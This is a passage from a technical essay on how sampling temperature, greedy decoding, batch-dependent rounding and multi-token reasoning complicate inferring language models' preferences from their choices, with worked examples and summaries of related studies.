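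A weak preference with little noise can produce the same choice probabilities as a strong preference with a lot of noise, so the replies alone are not enough to infer the strength of the preference. For example, a model with κ = 0.4 at T = 1 and another with κ = 0.8 at T = 2 have the same choice probabilities for every pair of portfolios if they share the same β.

If T is known, multiplying the first coefficient by T gives κ. Buchanan and Foster point out that running the experiment at several known temperatures adds no information, because each temperature rescales the same index. When the answer is a single token, varying the temperature tests only the software, because the log-odds at T = 0.5 must be twice those at T = 1 whatever the logits are.

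Even a known κ is hard to interpret as strength of preference. One portfolio might have a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation, and another a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation. By Buchanan and Foster's rounded estimates, the first is worth 5.3 percentage points of return more than the second to Gemma 4 31B, and 3.2 points more to Llama 3.1 8B. Multiplying by each model's logit scale gives logit gaps of 7.9 and 0.13. At T = 1, Gemma would choose the first portfolio 99.96% of the time and Llama 53% of the time.

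Perhaps Gemma weights the difference far more heavily, or perhaps both models weight it equally and Llama's choices reflect it less reliably. Setting T to 1 gives both decoders the same amount of noise in logits, but it doesn't show that a logit represents the same strength of preference in both networks. Economists face a similar problem with people and usually solve it by fixing the size of the noise by convention.

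Estimates from sampled replies can also be distorted if the true logit gap varies between pairs for reasons that the utility function leaves out. This variation flattens the fitted choice curve, just as a higher temperature would. A researcher with access to the logits can fit a straight line and treat the variation as error, which doesn't flatten the slope. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the worst fit of the five proprietary models, with a pseudo-R² of 0.425 against 0.634 to 0.886 for the others, and also the lowest estimated scale, 0.284. The poor fit of the utility function may partly explain the low scale.

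### Whether T = 1 is a natural setting

Many preference studies use T = 1, and some treat it as special. Buchanan and Foster write that it preserves the "native logit scale". In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare every pair of 144 teaching scenarios ten times at T = 1 to capture the natural variability of the model's responses.

The case for T = 1 comes from pre-training, which applies the softmax to the unscaled logits and adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. At T = 1 the decoder samples from the distribution that this training produced, and any other temperature distorts it. The probabilities of a base model, one that has had only pre-training, can also indicate how likely its answers are to be correct. If the model is well calibrated, answers to which it gives 70% are right about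 70% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks.

Preference studies mostly use post-trained models rather than base models. Post-training includes fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning that rewards good replies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. Models can also become more confident in an answer because the conversation presents it as their own rather than the user's.

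*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measures how reinforcement learning affects the first token of a reply, which matters most for one-letter answers. Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on instructions and then trained by reinforcement learning with scores from a separate reward model. The entropy of the first-token distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell steadily during the reinforcement learning. The model would therefore give less varied answers at T = 1 than it did before reinforcement learning.

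The evidence suggests that post-training changes logits less regularly than a change in temperature does. If it only multiplied every logit by the same factor, researchers could restore the old distribution by raising T by that factor. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with base models run at temperatures from 0.8 to 1. Both instruction tuning and a lower temperature reduced entropy, but the effect of tuning varied with model size, and in different ways in different model families, so no standard correction would work for all of them.

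*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the difference between them. If this means that the model became worse at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, changing the temperature could not fix it, because temperature does not change the ranking of tokens. The experiment also varied a training coefficient that rewards or penalises entropy, and overconfidence got worse when the coefficient favoured low entropy. The sharpness of the distribution at T = 1 therefore depends partly on a setting that the developer chose.

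Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same utility function, with target logit scales of 1, 2 and 4. If training had hit those targets exactly, two portfolios one point of value apart would have logit gaps of 1, 2 and 4. At T = 1, two sampled answers to the same question would then differ 39%, 21% and 4% of the time, even though all three versions would have the same utility function.

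People use the post-trained model, which is a good reason to study its distribution at T = 1 when describing how the model behaves by default. It is a weaker reason to treat the variability in the model's choices as part of its preferences, since a developer can change that variability while keeping the ranking of the options.

### Sampling temperature and sensitivity to value

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Jeff Helzner estimates α, an agent's sensitivity to value, from its choices. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large α almost always takes the option with the highest expected utility, given the beliefs and utilities that the statistical model assigns to the agent. This sensitivity is distinct from the sampling temperature T. If a language model's logit gaps were exactly κ times the differences in expected utility, α would equal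 κ/T, so halving T would double α.

Helzner tested how α responds to T in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks. In one, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose among gambles with prizes of up to $3 on urns, some of which had unknown contents. Each task had a pool of 30 items and about 100 problems with two to four options. Every problem appeared three times with the options in different positions, which gave 300 choices at each of five temperatures.

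The models first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose among the assessments rather than the original descriptions. An embedding model converted the assessments into lists of numbers, which the statistical analysis used to estimate the beliefs, utilities and α. The table shows the estimated change in α for each one-unit increase in temperature.

| Model and task | Change in α per unit of T | 90% credible interval | Probability that α falls as T rises |
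|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

Higher temperatures clearly lowered α in both GPT-4o experiments, and this result held under three alternative prior distributions for α. The Claude results are inconclusive. Claude's insurance experiment could reliably detect only slopes of about −36 or steeper, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. There is a 0.82 probability that GPT-4o's slope in that task is steeper than Claude's.

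Under the softmax, α for the final choice should fall as temperature rises, so the overall decline in GPT-4o's α is not surprising. The size of the decline is more informative. The next table compares GPT-4o's median estimates of α on the urns with the values expected if α were proportional to 1/T, starting from the estimate at T = 1.

| T | Estimated α | α if proportional to 1/T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | unlimited |
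| 0.3 | 107 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 120 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 56 |

The two columns are close at high temperatures but far apart at low ones. Uncertainty in the estimates does not explain the gap at T = 0.3. The interval for α at T = 1 starts at 57, which would imply an α of at least 190 at T = 0.3. The interval estimated at T = 0.3 ends at 164.

Some inconsistency must therefore come from something other than sampling noise in the final choice. At T = 0, the model may still pick different options when their positions change, or respond to details that the fitted utilities leave out. Both appear in the analysis as low sensitivity to expected utility. They cause most of the inconsistency at low temperatures, and sampling noise adds to it at higher ones.

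Temperature also affected the written assessments. Helzner's first write-up of the insurance experiment, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, notes that noise could enter through the assessments, the final choice, or both, and that the design cannot separate them. The estimated α describes the whole procedure, including the embedding model, and has no fixed relation to the sampling temperature.

Large logit gaps are another possible reason Claude showed no clear effect. If its preferred option led by 8 logits, the runner-up would have a probability of only 0.03% at T = 1, the highest setting Anthropic's interface allowed. Varying T between 0 and 1 would then hardly change the choices. Helzner had no access to Claude's logits and so could not check this.

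### Why stable utilities say little about the noise

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether temperature affected their results by fitting utilities to the choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures. The mean utilities of the outcomes at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. The number of samples per question affected GPT-4o's means more than temperature did.

This is good evidence that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on the chosen temperature. It provides little evidence about whether the variability is meaningful, because the correlation should be near 1 whether it is or not. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 3, 2 and 0 at T = 1. If the noise in the fitted model stays the same size, the same logits give utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0 at T = 2. The correlation between the two lists is exactly 1, because correlation ignores scale. But repeated choices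 between the first two outcomes would disagree 39% of the time at T = 1 and 47% at T = 2.

The check also covers only the means. Thurstone's model gives each outcome a variance as well, and doubling all the means and standard deviations would leave every choice probability unchanged. A higher temperature can therefore appear in the fit as smaller differences between the means, larger variances, or both, depending on how the researchers fix the scale. To find out whether the variances describe something stable about the outcomes, they would have to compare the variances across temperatures too.

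If the variability were pure decoder noise, the means would also be stable, because averaging over many comparisons removes such noise and leaves the underlying order. The result therefore supports ranking outcomes by average choices, but it gives no reason to interpret a 70–30 split as a mixed or hesitant preference.

### Which providers still allow the experiment

By late 2026, researchers could no longer run these experiments on some of the leading proprietary models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support custom values for temperature or top-p and does not return token probabilities. Users also cannot turn off its reasoning. A user's table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists the older GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning is off.

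Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, and warns that some values cause an error. The model always reasons before it answers, and developers cannot write the beginning of its reply. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* model card requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top-p to be 0.99 or unset.

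Google gave more access to token probabilities in at least one case. Buchanan and Foster could read first-token probabilities for some of their Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite tests in June 2026, so they needed only one query per prompt in those tests.

When the temperature is fixed, a researcher cannot tune the model to a human rate of inconsistency or repeat Helzner's experiment. The researcher can still estimate ratios such as risk aversion from repeated replies, if the fitted utility function is adequate, but can recover κ only if the provider discloses the temperature. Any change to that setting could also look like a change in the strength of the model's preferences. Compulsory reasoning is a separate obstacle, because temperature then affects every reasoning token as well as the final letter.

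Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that its interface, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature for Claude 5 Sonnet without returning an error. A researcher who missed the warning could test a full range of temperatures, find the same variability at every setting and conclude that the model's preferences were unusually robust to temperature.

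With models that answer in one token, a researcher can check whether the temperature setting works by finding a question on which the replies split about 70–30 at T = 1 and repeating it at T = 0.2. The odds should rise from 2.3 to 1 to about 69 to 1. If the split stays the same, the setting has had no effect.

This problem does not arise with open-weight models, because one run of the network gives the logits. A researcher can use them to calculate the probabilities of a one-token answer at any temperature without sampling.

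## Greedy decoding and choices without sampling noise

As the temperature falls, smaller gaps between logits are enough to make the decoder almost always pick the option with the higher logit. The table shows how often a decoder picks "A" over "B" when the logit of "A" is 0.01 higher in one prompt and 10 higher in another.

| T | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | over 99.999% |
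| 0.001 | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |

Greedy decoding always picks the option with the highest logit, however small its lead over the others. A model may therefore give the same answer a thousand times because of the decoder, even when it assigns the options almost equal probabilities.

Repeatable choices can also be incoherent, since a greedy decoder can pick x over y, y over z and z over x every time. Greedy decoding also hides changes in the strength of a preference that don't change the order. Suppose that adding a third portfolio to the prompt shrinks the gap between the first two from 4 logits to 1.3. At T = 1, the odds fall from 98:2 to 79:21, but the greedy answer stays the same. If the gap moves from 0.1 to −0.1 instead, the greedy answer reverses, although the odds barely change. Buchanan and Foster write that instability in the strength of preference becomes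 observable only near indifference, which is true of greedy answers but not of sampled ones.

A slight bias towards a letter can make a model choose that letter every time in the same way. Suppose a model has a bias of 0.2 logits towards the letter A and answers five questions, each with two options of nearly equal value.

| Content gap, option A over option B | Logit gap, "A" over "B" | P("A") at T = 1 | Greedy answer |
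|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 59% | A |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 56% | A |
| 0 | 0.20 | 55% | A |
| −0.05 | 0.15 | 54% | A |
| −0.15 | 0.05 | 51% | A |

Sampling gives "A" 55% of the time on average, and a researcher would need about 400 replies to tell that from an even split. Greedy decoding gives "A" five times out of five, even though the content favours B in the last two questions. When *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* had models choose between hotel rooms at temperature zero, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, but that result does not show how strongly the model favoured the first position.

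### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding makes no random draw, so the same logits always produce the same token, even when several tokens tie for the highest logit. As T approaches zero, the softmax splits the probability evenly among the tied tokens, but Hydari and Iqbal note that software typically picks the one with the lowest index in the vocabulary. Ties are fairly common because many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with little precision. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so two logits in that range whose exact values differ by 0.01 usually round to the same number.

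In practice, the logits are not always the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each logit depends on many long sums, so adding their terms in a different order changes its last digits.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changes in summation order to how the graphics processor schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this, because a processor can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and get identical results. It attributes the changes to batch size, since a server processes many users' requests together and splits up the sums differently depending on how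 many there are. The same batch always gives the same result, but users do not control how many other requests are processed with theirs.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B for 1,000 replies to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slows inference. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the inference engine SGLang adopted the approach.

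Later work has measured how close two tokens' logits must be for rounding to swap their order. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five open-weight models. In four of the models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 predictions by a small Qwen model run alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of them, all with a logit gap below 0.05. Running the model alone twice changed none, and neither did batching with 32-bit numbers. The less precise bfloat16 allows swaps across larger gaps. In a version of the model fine-tuned on maths problems, the median gap at a swap was 0.125 and the largest was 0.5.

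In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the most likely token changed between runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a gap of 0.125 logits. With a different hardware or batch setting, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

### How this differs from a draw from the softmax

At T = 1, softmax sampling between two tokens picks the one with the lower logit 27% of the time when the gap is one logit. In these tests, rounding never reversed the order of two tokens that far apart.

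In repeated draws from the softmax, a split of 992 to 8 would imply a gap of about 4.8 logits. In the Feynman test, however, the two continuations must have been nearly tied, because rounding was enough to swap them. The split probably reflects how often the server's batches happened to favour each one. With different traffic, the same model might have given 500 to 500 or 1,000 to 0.

Rounding also differs from random noise because the software does the arithmetic in only a few different orders. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the software added in the same order for all three. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one prompt to Qwen3-8B gave a different reply in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. A researcher could therefore repeat a question many times on a quiet server, see no variation,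 and get a different answer on a busy one.

Running greedy decoding with ten different random seeds does not give ten independent observations, because greedy decoding never uses the seed. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how test settings affect model rankings, notes that its seed has no effect at temperature zero.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the same rounding effects also shift token probabilities at higher temperatures. The shift is small for a one-letter answer, where a change of 0.1 in the logit gap moves the probability at T = 1 by at most 2.5 percentage points, far less than the sampling error in twenty or fifty replies. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) still found some variation in preference experiments at temperature zero, which it attributes to floating-point effects.

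### Variation across repeats and across wordings

Greedy decoding removes most variation between repeats of one prompt, but answers can still vary when the same question is given in different words, orders or formats, because each prompt has its own logits.

For a choice between two options, the two sources of variation add up exactly. Let p be the probability of choosing the first option, which may differ between wordings. If a researcher uses each wording equally often, then

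total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term is repeat variation and the second is prompt variation. The table applies the formula to a question with two wordings.

| Logit gaps under the two wordings | Share of variance due to wording at T = 1 | Same, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 3 and −3 | 82% | 100% |
| 0.1 and 3 | 24% | no variation |

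In the first row, the wording barely changes the model's probabilities, but it reverses the greedy choice. In the last row, the wording changes the gap by 2.9 logits, but the greedy choice stays the same. Counting reversals at temperature zero is therefore a poor measure of how much the wording matters. Comparing the logit gaps is better, or the choice rates at a positive temperature if the logits are hidden.

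Showing that a model's preferences are inconsistent requires evidence of variation across prompts, because a chooser with fixed Luce weights will give different answers to a repeated question without any change in how it values the options. Variation between answers to the same prompt supports only the more practical claim that a user cannot predict the next answer.

The prompts must also contain the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats differences between reworded prompts as measurement error only if the task, content and answer format stay the same. Under this standard, a change of format belongs in a separate test.

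Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much 12 models' answers to ten questions about values varied across ten repeats of one prompt and across 30 versions of the instructions. The versions differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they ran at deterministic settings, gave the same answer to each question on every repeat. Across the 30 versions, its ratings of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 to 10, had a standard deviation of 1.23.

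Nguyen and Ahmad also report that 25 of 29 versions disagreed with Claude's modal answer to that question. If the modal answer were the most common of those 29 answers, and all were whole numbers, the standard deviation would have to be above 2. The modal answer may instead come from the repeated runs.

They then add the two standard deviations and compare the sum with the spread between models. The sum was larger in 49 of 117 cases, which they take to mean that the survey cannot reliably distinguish those models. For the open-weight models, however, they measured variation across repeats at T = 1 and across wordings at T = 0, so a different temperature for the repeats would have changed the count.

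Which source of variation is larger depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For fluency, the figures are 4% and 34%. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had models label business texts and found that choices such as the wording or the model shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend budgeting separately for extra prompts and extra samples, since more samples from one prompt give no information about the others.

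### A logit model fitted to deterministic answers

The hotel study shows how a logit model can be interpreted when the decoder adds no noise. The researchers listed all 480 combinations of seven features, including price, view and access to the hotel's club, and paired them at random into 240 choices. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a room from each pair at temperature zero. The researchers fitted a multinomial logit to each model's answers and divided each other feature's coefficient by the price coefficient, adjusting for units, to get the model's willingness to pay for that feature. The table compares some results, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with those from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of hotel guests.

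| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

The multinomial logit includes a random error, but these answers involve no random draw. To see where the error comes from, write the logit gap between "A" and "B" in each choice as

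g = Δv + e

where Δv is the difference in value according to the fitted formula and e is everything the formula misses. For example, a model might value a harbour view only on high floors, while the formula gives the view the same value everywhere. Both terms are fixed for a given prompt, and the decoder answers "A" whenever g is above zero. Across the 240 choices, though, e varies. If it is unrelated to Δv and follows a logistic distribution with scale s, then among choices with the same Δv the model picks A with frequency

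exp(Δv/s) / (1 + exp(Δv/s))

This is the logit formula with s in place of the temperature. It parallels McFadden's second interpretation of random utility, except that the researcher draws from a population of questions rather than a population of people.

The paper uses this explanation to defend the use of temperature zero, describing the error as variation across dilemmas. Elsewhere it attributes the variability to "sampling noise", which cannot be the main source at temperature zero. It also assumes normally distributed errors, which are part of Thurstone's model, not the logit.

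Because s measures what the formula misses, large coefficients do not indicate strong preferences. With all features on a standard scale, the price coefficient was −13.25 for Gemini and −1.17 for Llama. Gemini's choices followed the formula more closely (its pseudo-R² was 0.92, against 0.63 for Llama), but its preference for lower prices is not necessarily eleven times as strong. Willingness to pay avoids this problem because it is a ratio of coefficients, so s cancels. Position bias can be converted to money in the same way. The fitted constants favour A by similar amounts, 1.98 for Llama and 2.42 for Gemini, but they are worth about HK$960 for Llama and HK$100 for Gemini.

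If the formula predicts every choice correctly, the logit model has no finite estimate. For example, when the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. A larger price coefficient then always fits the data better, even though the choices are highly consistent. Repeating the same questions at temperature zero would not help, because ten identical copies of the data would make the reported standard errors about three times smaller without adding any information.

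The researchers also ran each order of the rooms ten times at T = 0.7. The estimates were similar to those at temperature zero, as expected, because temperature has little effect on ratios of coefficients. The spread was widest for Llama and narrowest for Gemini. The check supports the estimates for these prompts but does not test whether they hold for others.

Changing the text mattered more. Shortening the description of the club to just a mention of access reduced Llama's willingness to pay for it from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Some of that drop is reasonable, because the longer description included breakfast and evening cocktails. But swapping the two rooms, which doesn't change the facts, also lowered Llama's value for a harbour view from HK$511 to HK$193. Some paraphrases even made Llama's estimates for certain features negative.

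## Choices that take many tokens

A model chooses a one-token answer with a single softmax. When it writes a sentence, or reasons before it answers, it computes a new softmax for every token, and each token it emits changes the logits at all later steps. Luce's rule still holds exactly within each step, but it does not carry over to the final choice, which can respond quite differently to temperature and to the removal of an alternative.

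### The probability of a whole answer

To get the probability of a whole answer, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose an answer can start with the token X, with probability 0.6, or Y, with probability 0.4. After X there are two equally likely endings, and after Y there is only one. The three whole answers have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Greedy decoding picks X because it is the more likely first token, so it produces an answer with probability 0.3, even though the most likely whole answer starts with Y.

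At T = 1, plain sampling produces each whole answer with exactly these probabilities, so it is a softmax over whole answers with their log probabilities as the logits. But the odds between whole answers can change when the decoder masks a token partway through. If it masks the second ending after X, the first ending gets all of X's probability and rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while Y stays at 0.4. The odds of the first X answer against Y therefore double from 0.75 to 1.5. Sampling without the mask and discarding replies that have the forbidden ending would keep the odds at 0.75.

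Suppose a model first writes "pony" or "bicycle" and then the colour. If the decoder masks one bicycle colour, the pony keeps its probability and the other bicycle gets the rest, which matches the sensible child's choices in Debreu's example. The order in which the model writes the parts of an option therefore affects which options act as substitutes, and that order can be an arbitrary choice of wording.

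### Temperature over tokens and over whole answers

Sampling temperature applies to each token separately. One could also apply a temperature to whole answers, by raising the probability of each answer to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. The table shows how often each method produces the answer that starts with Y.

| T | Temperature at each token | Temperature over whole answers |
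|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 37% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 61% |
| Limit as T approaches 0 | 0% | 100% |

At T = 0.5, token sampling squares the token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives Y a share of 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16), or 31%. Tempering the whole answers squares the answer probabilities, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives Y a share of 0.16/(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16), or 47%.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove the general result and call it a common misconception that the two methods are equivalent. Whole-answer tempering weights a first token by raising the probability of each full text that starts with it to a power, then adding the results. Token-level temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power. A low token temperature therefore favours tokens with many continuations of middling probability, while whole-answer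 tempering favours tokens that lead to a few very likely ones.

Temperature can change which of two answers is more likely, but only when answers are longer than one token. At T = 1, the Y answer is more likely than either X answer, but token sampling at T = 0.5 gives each X answer 35% and Y only 31%.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the distributions from token sampling and whole-answer tempering can be arbitrarily far apart, even for answers of two tokens. For example, suppose Y has a probability of 5% and only one ending, and X's 95% is spread evenly over 100,000 endings. At T = 0.5, token sampling produces the Y answer about 0.3% of the time, and whole-answer tempering produces it 99.6% of the time.

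Decoders don't offer whole-answer temperature as a setting because the sum in the denominator runs over every possible text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total is unknown:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the draft, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest.
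3. It accepts or rejects the new version according to the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, raised to the power 1/T, with a correction for how easily the rewriting step produces each version.

The third step uses only ratios, so the sum that is impossible to compute cancels. After enough rounds, the remaining text is approximately a draw from the sharpened distribution over whole answers. Karan and Du tested this with three small models on maths, coding and science questions. Without further training, the models did nearly as well as versions trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

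Later work has mostly tried to make the method more efficient. Zhou and colleagues noticed that a random cut usually rewrites a local detail rather than an early decision that matters more, such as whether to prove a theorem by induction or by contradiction. They cut where the entropy of the next token suddenly rises, and got better results on four benchmarks. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) adjusts the token probabilities as the text is generated instead of rewriting it, and reports a more than tenfold reduction in delay.

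These results support the view that reinforcement learning partly works by sharpening the distribution over whole answers. A higher sampling temperature does not reverse that kind of sharpening. If training had squared the whole-answer probabilities in the example, X would start 53% of answers instead of 60%. Raising the temperature would then push that figure towards 50%, further from the original 60%.

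The effects of temperature accumulate over a long text, unlike in a one-letter answer. Nakaishi and colleagues generated texts with a Pythia model of 160 million parameters and found that the statistics of the texts changed sharply at a temperature of about 1. Below that temperature the texts were repetitive, and well above it they were incomprehensible. The threshold may not apply to current models, which are far larger and have had post-training. But raising T to get more varied choices from a reasoning model also changes the quality of its reasoning.

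### An average of Luce rules

Suppose a model writes out some reasoning and then answers with a single label token. Once the reasoning is on the page, the answer comes from one softmax, so each line of reasoning r has its own set of Luce weights vᵣ. Someone who records only the answers sees an average over all the lines the model might have written:

P(a, M) = Σᵣ q(r) × [vᵣ(a) / Σ vᵣ(b)], where the inner sum runs over every b in M

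q(r) is the probability of the line of reasoning r, the product of its token probabilities. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's distribution over final answers as the same kind of average.

Economists call an average of logit rules a mixed logit. The hotel study rejected this model because one language model is not a population. That objection is reasonable for a model that answers immediately, but when a model reasons first, the lines of reasoning it could write form a population. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) use the same formula for the more familiar case of a population of users who each rate a model's responses by their own Luce rule.

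An average of Luce rules is generally not a Luce rule. For example, suppose two lines of reasoning are equally likely, and one gives three options the weights 9, 1 and 9 while the other gives them 1, 9 and 1.

| | First line | Second line | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two options on offer** | | | |
| P(first option) | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| P(second option) | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Odds, first against second | 9 | 0.11 | 1 |
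| **Three options on offer** | | | |
| P(first option) | 0.474 | 0.091 | 0.282 |
| P(second option) | 0.053 | 0.818 | 0.435 |
| P(third option) | 0.474 | 0.091 | 0.282 |
| Odds, first against second | 9 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Adding the third option doesn't change the odds between the first two within either line, so each line satisfies IIA, but their average violates it because both lines give the third option the same weight as the first. The third option therefore takes nearly half of the first option's share in the line where the first had the larger weight, and takes little from the second. With weights of 1,000 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the average odds of the first option against the second would fall almost exactly to one half, as for the pony and a bicycle.

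A failure of IIA is therefore weaker evidence of unstable values in a model that reasons first than in one that answers in a single token, because the failure could come from a mixture of stable considerations. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. So we can learn little about how a model arrived at its answers from the fact that a mixed logit fits them.

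If the lines' weights and probabilities both stay the same when the menu changes, the mixture has one testable consequence, regularity, which means that adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. But a language model writes its reasoning after reading the options, and a new option may change which line it takes. Suppose the third option is a decoy that neither line would ever choose, but "the first option is clearly better than the third" is an easy way to start an argument. If the decoy raises the probability of the first line from 50% to 70%, the first option's share rises from 50% to 66%, which violates regularity even though neither line's weights have changed.

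The mixture also changes how temperature affects the choice between two options. Suppose one token decides between two lines of reasoning, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. The first line leads to A 60% of the time and the second leads to A 10% of the time; otherwise they lead to B. At T = 1 the model therefore answers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the first line and then answers A. Anyone who uses temperature zero to find a reasoning model's "real" preference may get the option that the model chooses less often when it samples.

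### Separating the final token from the reasoning

The formula that split variance between repeats and wordings also works for lines of reasoning. Let pᵣ be the probability of choosing the first of two options after line r. Then

total variance = average of pᵣ(1 − pᵣ) + variance of pᵣ

The first term comes from the draw of the final token, and the second from differences between lines of reasoning. In the example with two options, pᵣ is 0.9 in one line and 0.1 in the other. The final token contributes 0.09 and the reasoning contributes 0.16, which is 64% of the total variance of 0.25.

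A model that gives each option 50% and answers immediately also has a variance of 0.25, all of it from the final token. Its replies would produce the same table of counts as those of a model that first writes one of two arguments and then mostly follows it. Lowering the temperature of the final token alone distinguishes the two cases. The immediate answers then settle on one letter, or depend on how the software handles a tie, while the reasoned answers still split 50–50.

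With an open-weight model, a researcher can measure both terms directly by sampling many chains of reasoning, stopping each just before the label, and reading pᵣ from the logits. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses this method but computes the entropy of the answer, given the reasoning up to a certain step, instead of the variance.

If the logits aren't available, estimating the final token's share requires sampling more than one answer after the same line of reasoning, and two per line are enough. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a suitable design, sampling several final solutions for each of several reasoning traces, but its purpose is to find more correct answers. Two answers from the same line disagree with a probability of twice the first term, and two answers from separate lines disagree with a probability of twice the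 total. In the example, these rates are 18% and 50%, so the final token's share is 18/50, or 36%.

Even with more answers per line, the variance across lines in the share of first-option answers overstates the effect of reasoning, because the shares also contain sampling error. The excess is the first term divided by the number of answers per line, so the variance would be about 0.18 with four answers per line, when the true figure is 0.16.

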